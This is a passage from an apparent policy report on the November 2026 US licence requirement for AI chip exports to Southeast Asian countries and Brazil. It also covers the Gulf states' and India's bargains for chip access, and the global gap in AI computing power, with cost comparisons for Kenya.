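Other Indonesians were blunter. In an editorial of 23 November, The Jakarta Post warned that the rivalry between Washington and Beijing could turn Indonesia into "collateral damage", since the country had little control over the semiconductor race. It noted that the data-centre industry had only recently begun to attract substantial investment. Dyah Ayu, a researcher at the Jakarta think tank CELIOS, told CNA that Indonesian operators might find it harder to build their own capacity and end up as customers of global providers. This concerned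 Ayu more than investors moving elsewhere, and the worry is reasonable because American-owned companies are exempt.

### Singapore

Singapore's ministers have concentrated on keeping what they call "trusted access" to American technology. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, used the phrase at a conference in the United States on the day BIS announced the rule. She also mentioned the roughly 6,000 American companies in Singapore, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Two ministries repeated the phrase in a joint statement on 17 November. They said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*.

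On the same day, Teo spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement to work on continued access. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then went further and offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore were using the chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026).

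Wong said in Canberra on 24 November that Singapore did not enforce American export controls, but did not want companies to use the country to evade them. The two governments were therefore working on a way for the United States to "do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore's own investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed concerned possible breaches of Singaporean law. Wong's distinction preserves Singapore's authority over its own law, but in practice it could give American officials a larger role in checking companies in Singapore.

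Singapore's ministers had a complaint similar to Malaysia's. Wong said the United States had provided only some of the information Singapore had requested about Megaspeed, and Teo said the American server maker Supermicro had given investigators very little help. On 27 November Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said Singapore was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring. He added that it needed evidence from other countries because its officials could not investigate abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026). The United States wants these governments to stop diversion, but American companies and agencies hold much of the evidence about who bought the chips and where they went.

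Kevin Chen, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, criticised Washington more openly. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, he wrote on 3 December that the United States was increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense. He also argued that neither the allegations about Megaspeed nor the renting of chips to Chinese companies should have surprised American officials. People had known for years that Chinese companies could legally rent the chips, and Megaspeed had advertised such services on its website.

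### Thailand

On 13 November, three days before the rule, a Thai newspaper reported that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, had said American policy was unlikely to affect Thailand even if it caused problems elsewhere. He also said that Chinese investors and companies in the American chip supply chain would still invest hundreds of billions of baht. UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口* cites these remarks in its report on the rule.

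The first official comments after the announcement were calm. Central bank spokesperson Chayawadee Chai-Anant said that the measure was not a complete ban and required companies to provide additional documents, according to UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片出口管制*. That description understates the change, because BIS can refuse a licence even when the documents are in order. The bank expected some effect on data centres and planned to discuss it with companies.

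Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that the country would scrutinise data centres that imported high-end chips and act against any that re-exported them. Kirida said the government would also have to talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming". According to The Thaiger, Kirida warned that new projects might never be finished if they could not get American approval, but expected less effect on data centres already offering AI services.

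Thai businesses disagreed about how much the rule would hurt. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators. Supparat Sivapetchranat, vice-chair of the Thai data centre association, thought Thailand had been relatively lucky. The government had only just begun allocating electricity to new data centres, so many operators had not yet signed contracts with Chinese customers and could still look for other customers. UDN's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局* quotes Supparat as saying the damage would have been greater if the government had allocated the power six months earlier.

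At an industry conference in Bangkok on 26 November, a manager at a Chinese contractor said that some potential clients had paused their projects, according to UDN's *美國收緊AI晶片管制*. The manager was not optimistic about the short term, because data centres that could not get high-end chips would struggle to attract customers, and said that Chinese customers had driven much of the industry's recent growth. The same article reports that the head of the Thai branch of Telehouse, a Japanese-owned data-centre company, did not expect a direct effect on the industry.

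Checking customers may also be harder than ministers suggest. Thuntee Sukchotrat, who runs a Thai software company, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in an interview carried by UDN that someone could log in through an authorised account and still be using a service that needed a licence. A data centre therefore has to find out who owns its customer and who ultimately benefits from the computing power, while protecting personal data and business secrets. Thuntee was unsure whether Thailand's current regulators could supervise all this.

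US pressure on Thailand continued at a Senate hearing on 3 December, where the committee chair, Tim Scott, named Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia as places where Chinese developers were reportedly using American chips remotely. He called this unacceptable, according to The Thaiger's *US Senate warns China may access US AI chips via Thailand*.

### Brazil

The Brazilian government stressed that the rule requires authorisation and is not a ban. It said it could not yet assess the effect on imports, and it set up a task force to do so. Exame reports that the group's leaders are Márcio Elias Rosa, minister for industry and trade, and Esther Dweck, minister for public management and innovation. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) notes that the rule could also affect the government's planned purchase of a supercomputer.

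Several Brazilian officials told the press in private on 17 November that Brazil might negotiate or contest the restrictions, but that the government was not significantly concerned. They also said that the United States had broad control over the production and supply of these chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*.

The Brazilian software association ABES, which represents about 2,000 companies, objected to the exemption for American-owned buyers. It said the rule could create unequal competition between Brazilian companies and the subsidiaries of American ones. It also worried about universities and research centres that need advanced computing. ABES wanted Brazil to negotiate with the United States and cooperate on export controls, and did not ask the government to reject the rule.

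Igor Lucena, an economist at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and research institution, was much more pessimistic. Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil* reports his opinion that the restrictions could be one of the most severe sanctions the United States has ever imposed on Brazil. Without the chips, he said, the country could develop only AI of low or medium complexity. That would follow if Washington refused most licences and Brazilian developers could not rent chips from American cloud companies, but the rule allows them to rent chips this way. Lucena also thought the listing showed American displeasure with Brazil's regulation of large technology companies. Washington gave other reasons, and his explanation does not account for the listing of the four Southeast Asian countries, though the dispute over regulation may have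 played some part in Brazil's case.

Juliana Antonelli, director of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, accepted the security argument but objected to the rule. Her *Entre Washington e Pequim* (2026) says that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries, but that Brazil now needs a foreign government's permission for some decisions about its own infrastructure. That objection would stand even if BIS approved every application.

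### Could the Southeast Asian countries respond together?

M Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Jakarta think tank CSIS Indonesia, wants Indonesia to coordinate with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He also told CNA that the government should study its import data to find out how many AI chips enter Indonesia and who uses them, which would help answer American concerns. The four countries could share such data and agree on similar customer checks, making it harder for smugglers to move from one country to the next.

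All four belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose leaders met in Manila just as the rule came out, but their governments answered Washington separately. The American rules treat ASEAN members differently. BIS presumes approval for chips going to Vietnam and refusal for Myanmar, which is under a US arms embargo, and the Philippines is not on any of the lists. Members that do not face the new requirement have less reason to oppose it.

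The four listed countries also compete for the same data centres. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted it to set the standard for trusted AI data centres. If Singapore obtained easier terms, it could attract projects that might otherwise go to Johor or Batam. Singapore could therefore lose by tying its case to that of Indonesia, which has weaker export controls.

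### Why have the governments not contested the rule?

Dependence on American chips is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Brazilian officials cited American control of the supply when they discussed how to respond, and Thailand's vice minister wanted talks to make sure the chips arrived. A government that depends on BIS for licences has good reason to avoid starting a public dispute with it.

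The rule adds to that incentive by rewarding cooperation and threatening further penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026), these could include new barriers to exports of other kinds of semiconductor. No minister has publicly cited fear of penalties as a reason for cooperating, so the effect on their decisions is an inference.

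Some governments, most clearly Singapore's, also have their own reasons for stopping diversion. According to Teo, Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested in the company. Singapore depends on its reputation as a trading hub, and false declarations are an offence under its own law. Malaysia introduced its permit rule more than a year before the American licence requirement, though perhaps partly in response to American pressure. There is less sign of independent concern in Brazil, where Washington has not alleged deliberate diversion.

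There is good evidence that Singapore hopes for easier treatment. It has asked for continued access and is negotiating practical arrangements. Helberg encouraged that hope by saying that "trustworthy entities" would continue to get American technology. The United Arab Emirates had obtained better terms only four months earlier. Indonesia and Thailand have also asked for talks, but mainly about how the licences will work and whether the chips will arrive. Malaysia and Brazil have not publicly asked for an exemption.

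Some officials may be waiting to see how BIS uses its powers. Brazil has said it cannot yet judge the effect, and none of the ministers quoted here has said whether their government will file formal comments on the rule before the January deadline.

Trade talks may also explain the caution, but the evidence for this is weaker. Chen notes that new American tariffs dominated the headlines in the week before his article, so these governments had other issues to settle with Washington. None of the ministers quoted here publicly linked their response on chips to trade talks.

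## What do countries give in return for American chips?

Countries that want American chips have offered the United States investment, security guarantees and promises to distance themselves from Chinese suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has offered the most and obtained the best terms. India has less money to offer, but it has a large market and many engineers. Malaysia signed a trade agreement that calls for it to align with American export controls, but it may never ratify the agreement.

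### The United Arab Emirates

During President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. According to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026), the campus's centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that a preliminary 2025 agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

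The chips came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive up to 35,000 GB300s, an Nvidia chip newer and more powerful than the H100. Accounts differ on whether that limit applied to each company or to both combined. On 8 May 2026, a year after the campus announcement, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the first batch had arrived.

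In return for American chips, the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). That is more than twice the country's annual economic output. The money is meant for energy and manufacturing as well as AI. It will be years before anyone can check whether the UAE has kept its promise.

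The American approval also came with security conditions. The UAE had to set up what officials call a Regulated Technology Environment, with safeguards that both governments oversee. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had already taken measures against diversion and unauthorised remote access, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*.

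The UAE also agreed to remove Huawei equipment, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in China. G42 made another concession well before the large chip approvals, selling its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Otaiba now describes the UAE as "all in on American tech".

In July 2026, BIS eased the UAE's access to American chips. Its stated reasons, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), include the country's export controls and its cooperation with an American export control officer stationed there, both of which bear on whether chips will reach China. BIS also cites two reasons that have little to do with that risk: more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's help during Operation Epic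 Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026.

G42 and its affiliate Core42 can now receive advanced chips without a licence, as can eight American companies operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. The approval for the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, while the American companies' approval has no such deadline. By that date, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply to keep the approval. The UAE has the best terms of any developing country, but it has obtained only temporary access for its own leading AI companies.

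The UAE is the only member of its new country group that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments agree on common lists of sensitive goods. Freifeld reports that earlier licences for G42 were contentious in Washington, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, raised a further objection to the July rule, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump. The purchase alone would not show that it influenced the rule.

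### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has made a similar bargain through Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. The kingdom promised that month to invest $600 billion in the United States and raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House. The Commerce Department approved the GB300 chips during the same visit.

Humain's plans are much larger than its approvals. The first phase of its 2025 deal with Nvidia was for 18,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). In November 2025 the company said it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips within three years, some of them in data centres in the United States. Washington authorised 35,000 that day, less than 6% of the planned total. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the first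 shipment shortly before the end of 2025, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. In October 2026 the company announced about 27,000 more, in phases running into 2027.

The kingdom also has abundant land and cheap energy, which American AI companies need. Elon Musk's company xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre there with Humain, and Amazon's cloud business plans to install and run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh. Fifty of the 84 megawatts of capacity that Humain announced in October are for an unnamed American customer. Some of the chips in Saudi Arabia are therefore for American companies, which also benefit from the export approvals.

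Humain has invested in American start-ups too. It led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models and agreed to move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia. Luma's chief executive told Semafor that the export approvals had removed the biggest uncertainty (*Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). But Saudi Arabia was not moved to a more trusted country group, as the UAE was, and sales to Humain still need licences, although BIS presumes approval.

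### India

India's complaint about American chip rules began when the AI Diffusion Rule placed it in the middle tier. C Raja Mohan, an Indian scholar at the National University of Singapore, wrote in *India and the United States* (Raja Mohan, 2026) that the tier's cap on chip imports obstructed India's efforts to train large AI models. BIS never enforced the cap, though it could still have discouraged companies from planning large projects. Raja Mohan wrote as an analyst, and his complaint is not an official Indian position.

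India chose to negotiate. On 20 February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, it became the tenth country to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on the AI supply chain. The Wire reports that India signed a separate agreement with the United States the same day, the AI Opportunity Partnership.

*Crucial joint announcement* (Kerala Kaumudi, 2026) reproduces the partnership text, which is firmer about regulation than about chips. Both governments "pledge to adopt" rules that favour innovation and investment, but they only "intend" to cooperate on access to processors. The text includes no number of chips and no exemption from future licence requirements. The promise on regulation applies to both countries, but it requires little change from the Trump administration, which already wanted light regulation, whereas India might have wanted stricter rules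 later.

Raja Mohan sees an exchange between countries that need each other. India wants American computing power and investment, such as Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. The United States wants India's engineers and its market, and hopes that Indian mineral processing can reduce its dependence on China.

The two governments were also settling a dispute over trade and oil. Earlier that month, Trump said Prime Minister Narendra Modi had agreed to stop buying Russian oil, and Washington removed a 25% penalty tariff on Indian goods. India's foreign ministry did not confirm the promise and said the country would keep several sources of supply. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) described the Pax Silica signing as part of a reset in relations. The partnership text does not mention oil, so any link between oil and chips is an inference from the timing.

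Buyers in India do not generally need a licence, and they did not before India signed. Signing may have gained India goodwill in case Washington extends the requirement again, but India has not relied on that alone. The South Asian Herald (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official who signed for India, warned at a Pax Silica meeting in June 2026 against depending too much on any one source of supply.

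### What Pax Silica membership is worth

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and chips to models. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on protecting sensitive technology. The declaration does not appear to be binding like a treaty, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, and nothing in it entitles a member to chips.

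Membership has given Singapore little protection from export controls. On 15 November 2026 it signed a further declaration in San Francisco with the United States, India, Qatar, the UAE and five other members. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which calls for working groups on supply chains and security. On 16 November BIS announced the licence requirement that covers Singapore. Exports of advanced chips to Qatar and Kazakhstan, which are also members, still need licences.

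Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, calls it a "coalition of capabilities" whose members are chosen for their industries and companies. By June 2026 it included Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists no African member. The Philippines is offering land for an industrial hub north of Manila. Indonesia has large deposits of nickel and silica sand, which the industry needs, but it has not signed.

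Washington has also used the group to win support for its approach to regulation. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which expresses a wish to promote entrepreneurship and innovation. Helberg said governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction". The statement's wording is loose enough to allow most national AI laws, but a government that signed it may find it harder to defend a strict law against American objections.

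### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell American AI more widely, including to countries that could not negotiate an agreement like the UAE's. Groups of American-led companies propose packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications, and the Commerce Secretary decides which to support after consulting other departments. In March 2026 the Commerce Department said it would accept proposals for 90 days from 1 April.

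The Fudan analysis describes two kinds of group. One offers a complete package that any approved foreign buyer can order. The other forms around a particular project, such as a single country's health system, and supplies only what that project needs. A ministry with few specialists might welcome a package whose parts already work together, but it would find it harder to replace one part later, for example by running a Chinese model on the American chips. The president's order requires the packages to comply with American export controls, so official support does not remove the need for a licence.

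American officials present this as a way for other countries to gain control over their AI. At the New Delhi summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI and promoted "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Raja Mohan explains that Kratsios meant combining American technology with a country's own data, languages and companies. This approach could give a government a good deal of control over how its hospitals or schools use AI, but the United States would still control the supply of chips.

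The worldwide licensing plan that BIS dropped in March 2026 would have been much more demanding. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced the lightest checks. A buyer wanting more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government and "matching investment" in American AI. This would have extended the Gulf bargain to all purchases of that size, on terms only very rich countries could have afforded.

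### Malaysia's trade agreement

Malaysia accepted an export-control clause as part of a wider tariff deal. Its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, signed on 26 October 2025, calls for Malaysia to align with American export controls. In return for this and other concessions, the United States lowered its tariff from an initial 47% to about 19%. Malaysia was therefore bargaining for access to American customers, and the agreement included no promise of chips.

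The clause has not taken effect. The agreement enters into force only after both governments confirm in writing that they have completed their own procedures, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026). On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal, and Washington then imposed a 10% tariff on all countries, whether or not they had made concessions. In March Trade Minister Johari called the agreement "null and void", according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*.

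Malaysia's later statements were less final. In June, Johari told Parliament that the pact remained unratified (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In July, he said the government would assess the pact and consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

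In Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026), Ajay Srivastava of the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, asked why any government would keep costly concessions if its exports would face the same tariff without them. His group also noted that Washington had opened new trade investigations into countries that had already made deals.

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS weighs Malaysia's own export controls when it decides on licences, which gives Washington another way to seek the same alignment. Even if Malaysia doesn't ratify the trade agreement, its companies still need the licences.

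### Who has little to bargain with?

Countries have gained the most access so far by offering capital. Few developing countries could promise even a hundredth of what the UAE has pledged. Cheap energy and land can attract American data centres, as in Saudi Arabia, but a country also needs reliable power and good network connections. The size of India's market gives it influence that a country of five million people cannot have.

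Minerals help less than one might expect. Indonesia's nickel did not keep it off the November list. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but it is under a US arms embargo, and BIS presumes it will refuse licences to export advanced chips there. Minerals are most useful in these talks when a country can also refine them, because Washington is worried about China's dominance in refining.

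Small, poor states with little industry, many of them in Africa, have the least to offer. Most do not currently need to bargain for permission to buy chips, because ordinary sales to them need no licence. Their weak position matters more when they seek investment or loans, and it would matter for chips if BIS required licences for those sales.

Global South countries outside the Gulf have some influence. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, argued early in Trump's second term that American AI policy concentrated on a few wealthy Gulf states and mostly overlooked the rest of the Global South. It warned that governments would largely ignore American complaints about their ties with China if the United States offered them nothing useful. It also noted that smaller states such as Costa Rica and Uruguay can be useful partners at the United Nations.

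Carnegie wanted Washington to help finance data centres in larger countries such as Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. In return, Washington would ask them to align with American export controls, meet security standards and remove Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. This would extend the bargain to countries without the Gulf states' wealth, but they would have to make some of the same political choices.

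### Ordinary diplomacy or conditional dependence?

Governments have long traded access to technology for investment or political support, and the countries in these agreements wanted the deals. The UAE's ambassador said his country had "made a choice". The United States also needs things from its partners, which gives them some room to negotiate. Security conditions are easy to defend on this view, since a seller worried that its chips will be diverted has good reason to ask who will use them.

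Demands unrelated to diversion are harder to defend. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the withdrawn March draft could help stop chips from spreading to the wrong users. But he also said its worldwide scope raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over allies. The Fudan academics go further and call the United States a gatekeeper that lets others use its computing power only on its own terms. They write from the country the controls target, but BIS's own reasons for favouring the UAE, which include investment and help in a war, support part of their argument.

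The agreements also leave partner countries more exposed than the United States if either side changes its mind. Once the UAE has built data centres around American chips and removed Chinese equipment, going back would be slow and expensive, while BIS can change its rules in a day. Partners can withdraw their concessions, as Malaysia may yet do, but that does not give them another supplier of the most advanced chips.

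Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that American policy is too unpredictable for other countries to rely on AI systems they do not control. It recommends that they spread their digital infrastructure across several like-minded states. The UAE has decided against this, and Otaiba has said publicly that it is "not diversifying away" from American technology.

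## How unequal is access to computing power, and why?

The gap between countries in AI computing power, known as the compute divide, is older than most of the American licence requirements for exporting chips to countries other than China. Nobody can measure it exactly, because companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own or where they keep them. Researchers instead count what they can observe, such as the largest data centres and the chips that cloud companies advertise.

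### Where can customers rent AI chips?

The most detailed census of AI chips for rent is *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), from the University of Oxford. It covers nine cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe that together have about 70% of the world market. These companies group their data centres into "regions", each a cluster of linked sites near a city, and customers choose which region will run their work. The researchers used the companies' websites and customer interfaces to see which chips each region offered.

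ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, 132 of which offered AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training models and nine had only chips suited to running them. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), more than 150 countries had neither. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in any of these regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

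Whether a country counts as equipped for training depends on how new its chips are. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes a first, smaller census that the same team took in October 2023. It places countries offering Nvidia's A100 or H100 in the "Compute North", those with only the V100, a chip from 2017, in the "Compute South", and those with no AI chips for rent in the "Compute Desert". Seventeen countries and territories were in the Compute North. Apart from China, the only Group of 77 members among them were India and Singapore.

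The rise from 17 to 24 suggests that training chips are spreading, although the later census also covered three more companies. The 2023 census found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but none of these countries appears in the later results. A country's status in the census can therefore change when a company alters its services or researchers change which chips they count.

Neither census shows how many chips a region has, so a region with a hundred counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. Experts the Oxford team interviewed thought American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, which would make the real gap wider. On the other hand, the researchers left out smaller local cloud companies and clusters that companies build for their own use.

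The OECD now collects similar data automatically. It also distinguishes chips that can adapt an existing model from those that can train a new one. But its data still do not include the number of chips, and they do not yet cover Huawei, which sells cloud services in Brazil and other developing countries.

### How much computing power does each country have?

Estimates of total computing power show an even greater concentration. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it tracked, and China had 15%. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) gives the same shares for the 500 largest known clusters, leaving 10% for the rest of the world. Its figures also describe 2025, so they are probably not independent confirmation of Epoch AI's. They also predate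 the large chip shipments to the Gulf.

The cluster data have large gaps. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports the group's own estimate that its data cover only 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* notes that reporting varies between companies and that Epoch AI rounds the specifications of Chinese systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since many owners rent out their chips. For example, a bank in Lagos may use a cluster in Virginia.

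Epoch AI now tracks the biggest data centres using satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The five most powerful sites on its July list were all in the United States. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. That is roughly 30 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import under its basic cap. In August the directory listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia and none in Africa or South America. Those two continents may still have AI chips, because Epoch AI concentrates on very large sites.

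New construction is unlikely to close the gap soon. In September 2025, more than 23 gigawatts of data-centre capacity was under construction worldwide, about three-quarters of it in the United States, according to Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research company BloombergNEF.

The poorest countries also lack ordinary computing capacity. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people but less than 0.1% of the capacity in data centres that rent space to many companies, according to *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 World Bank report. This measure includes computers not used for AI and leaves out the data centres that large cloud companies build for themselves.

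Trade figures suggest that poor countries rent little computing power from abroad to make up for their lack of local chips. American companies make an estimated 87% of the world's cloud exports. In 2023, high-income countries bought 84% of these American exports, lower-middle-income countries bought 2%, and low-income countries' share rounded to zero. The World Bank warns that these statistics miss many sales, partly because cloud companies sell through foreign subsidiaries. The statistics also cover all cloud services, so they are only a rough guide to who rents AI chips.

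### What does one server cost in Kenya?

Prices help explain these figures. The World Bank puts Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, at $30,000 to $40,000 each. At $35,000 each, the eight chips in a typical AI server cost $280,000, excluding the rest of the machine, a building and electricity.

Renting avoids that initial expense. The World Bank cites an Amazon price of $98 an hour, which was the original rate for a machine with eight H100s. Other companies charge less and prices change often, so the rental figures below are at the high end.

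The table compares these costs with economic output per person, a rough measure of average income. In 2024, that output was about $2,200 in Kenya and $86,000 in the United States.

| Purchase | Cost | Equivalent output of one person in Kenya | Equivalent output of one person in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Blackwell chips | $280,000 | 127 years | 3.3 years |
| An eight-chip machine for 30 days | About $71,000 | 32 years | 10 months |
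| One-eighth of that machine for 100 hours | About $1,200 | 7 months | 5 days |

Income affects what universities can spend and what customers can pay for a product, although few individuals in either country would buy a server, and a Kenyan bank could afford one more easily than a small American college. The last row is the most relevant to a student or a new company. A hundred hours on one chip is enough to adapt a small open-weight model to a local language, and in Kenya that time costs more than half of what an average person produces in a year.

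The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* describes Kenyan start-ups whose staff work at night because renting foreign chips is cheaper then. In Argentina, the computer scientist Nicolás Wolovick does AI research with outdated chips in a converted classroom.

### Why is the gap so wide?

Export rules cannot explain most of the gap. When the Oxford team took its first census in October 2023, American chip controls applied mainly to China. Yet Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa offered only V100 chips, which even China could import freely. That census predates the later controls, so it cannot show how much they have added to the gap.

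One reason is that cloud companies first put their best chips where the first large AI developers were, mostly in the United States. Developers elsewhere could train their models there with little loss of speed, so their demand did not necessarily lead to new data centres in their own countries. Lehdonvirta and colleagues think this pattern could last. They also consider the simpler explanation that new chips reach distant markets late, in which case the gap should narrow over time.

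Small local demand makes it harder to catch up. Sub-Saharan Africa has 16% of the world's people but produces 2% of its economic output, so a data centre there has fewer potential customers. An AI chip loses value whether or not anyone uses it. A $35,000 chip that lasts four years costs about $1 per hour of use if it runs constantly, but about $5 if customers use it only a fifth of the time. A company with customers around the world can keep its chips in use more of the time than one that serves a single small country.

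Borrowing also costs more in many developing countries, because lenders worry about political instability, inflation and unpredictable regulation. A company that borrowed $280,000 for chips and repaid the loan in four equal yearly instalments would pay about $323,000 in total at 6% interest, but about $400,000 at 16%.

Electricity is a problem mainly when the supply is unreliable. An eight-chip H100 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts, so paying an extra 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $9,000 a year, which is little compared with the price of the chips. Power cuts can be more expensive because they interrupt work and force the owner to buy generators and fuel. The World Bank cites a 2020 finding by the International Energy Agency that more than 60% of developing countries faced significant problems with energy security.

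Weak internet connections keep people from using chips remotely. A growing number of undersea cables reach Africa, but the World Bank says much of their capacity goes unused because too few lines carry data inland. A start-up in a coastal city may therefore have good access to foreign data centres while a hospital a few hundred kilometres inland does not.

Many countries, including most rich ones, charge no import duty on computers and chips under a 1996 World Trade Organization agreement. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa have not joined it, so they can set their own rates. A 10% duty would add $28,000 to the price of the eight chips in the example. That is less than the extra interest, and a government could remove the duty much faster than it could fix a power grid.

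Even cheap computing power is of little use without people who know how to run it. Cloud companies often give free credits to researchers and start-ups, but the World Bank finds that many credits in developing countries go unused because technical skills are scarce. Okolo and Raji cite a 2023 estimate that 42% of top AI researchers worldwide move abroad, though it does not show how many leave poorer countries. Emigration can also lead to more emigration, because researchers who cannot get chips at home have another reason to leave.

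### Why location matters when chips can be rented abroad

The distance to a data centre causes delay. Light in a fibre-optic cable would take about 63 milliseconds to travel from Nairobi to Frankfurt and back by the most direct route, and real cables follow longer ones. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice. Live speech translation and remote control of machines are more sensitive to delay, especially if the software exchanges several messages with the data centre for each task. No user is waiting while a model is trained, so training can happen almost anywhere.

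The law may also require certain data to stay in the country. A hospital that cannot send patient records abroad can use AI on them only if the chips are in the country too. Data that leaves the country is subject to foreign laws. Keeping it at home does not always prevent this, because the CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, lets investigators demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

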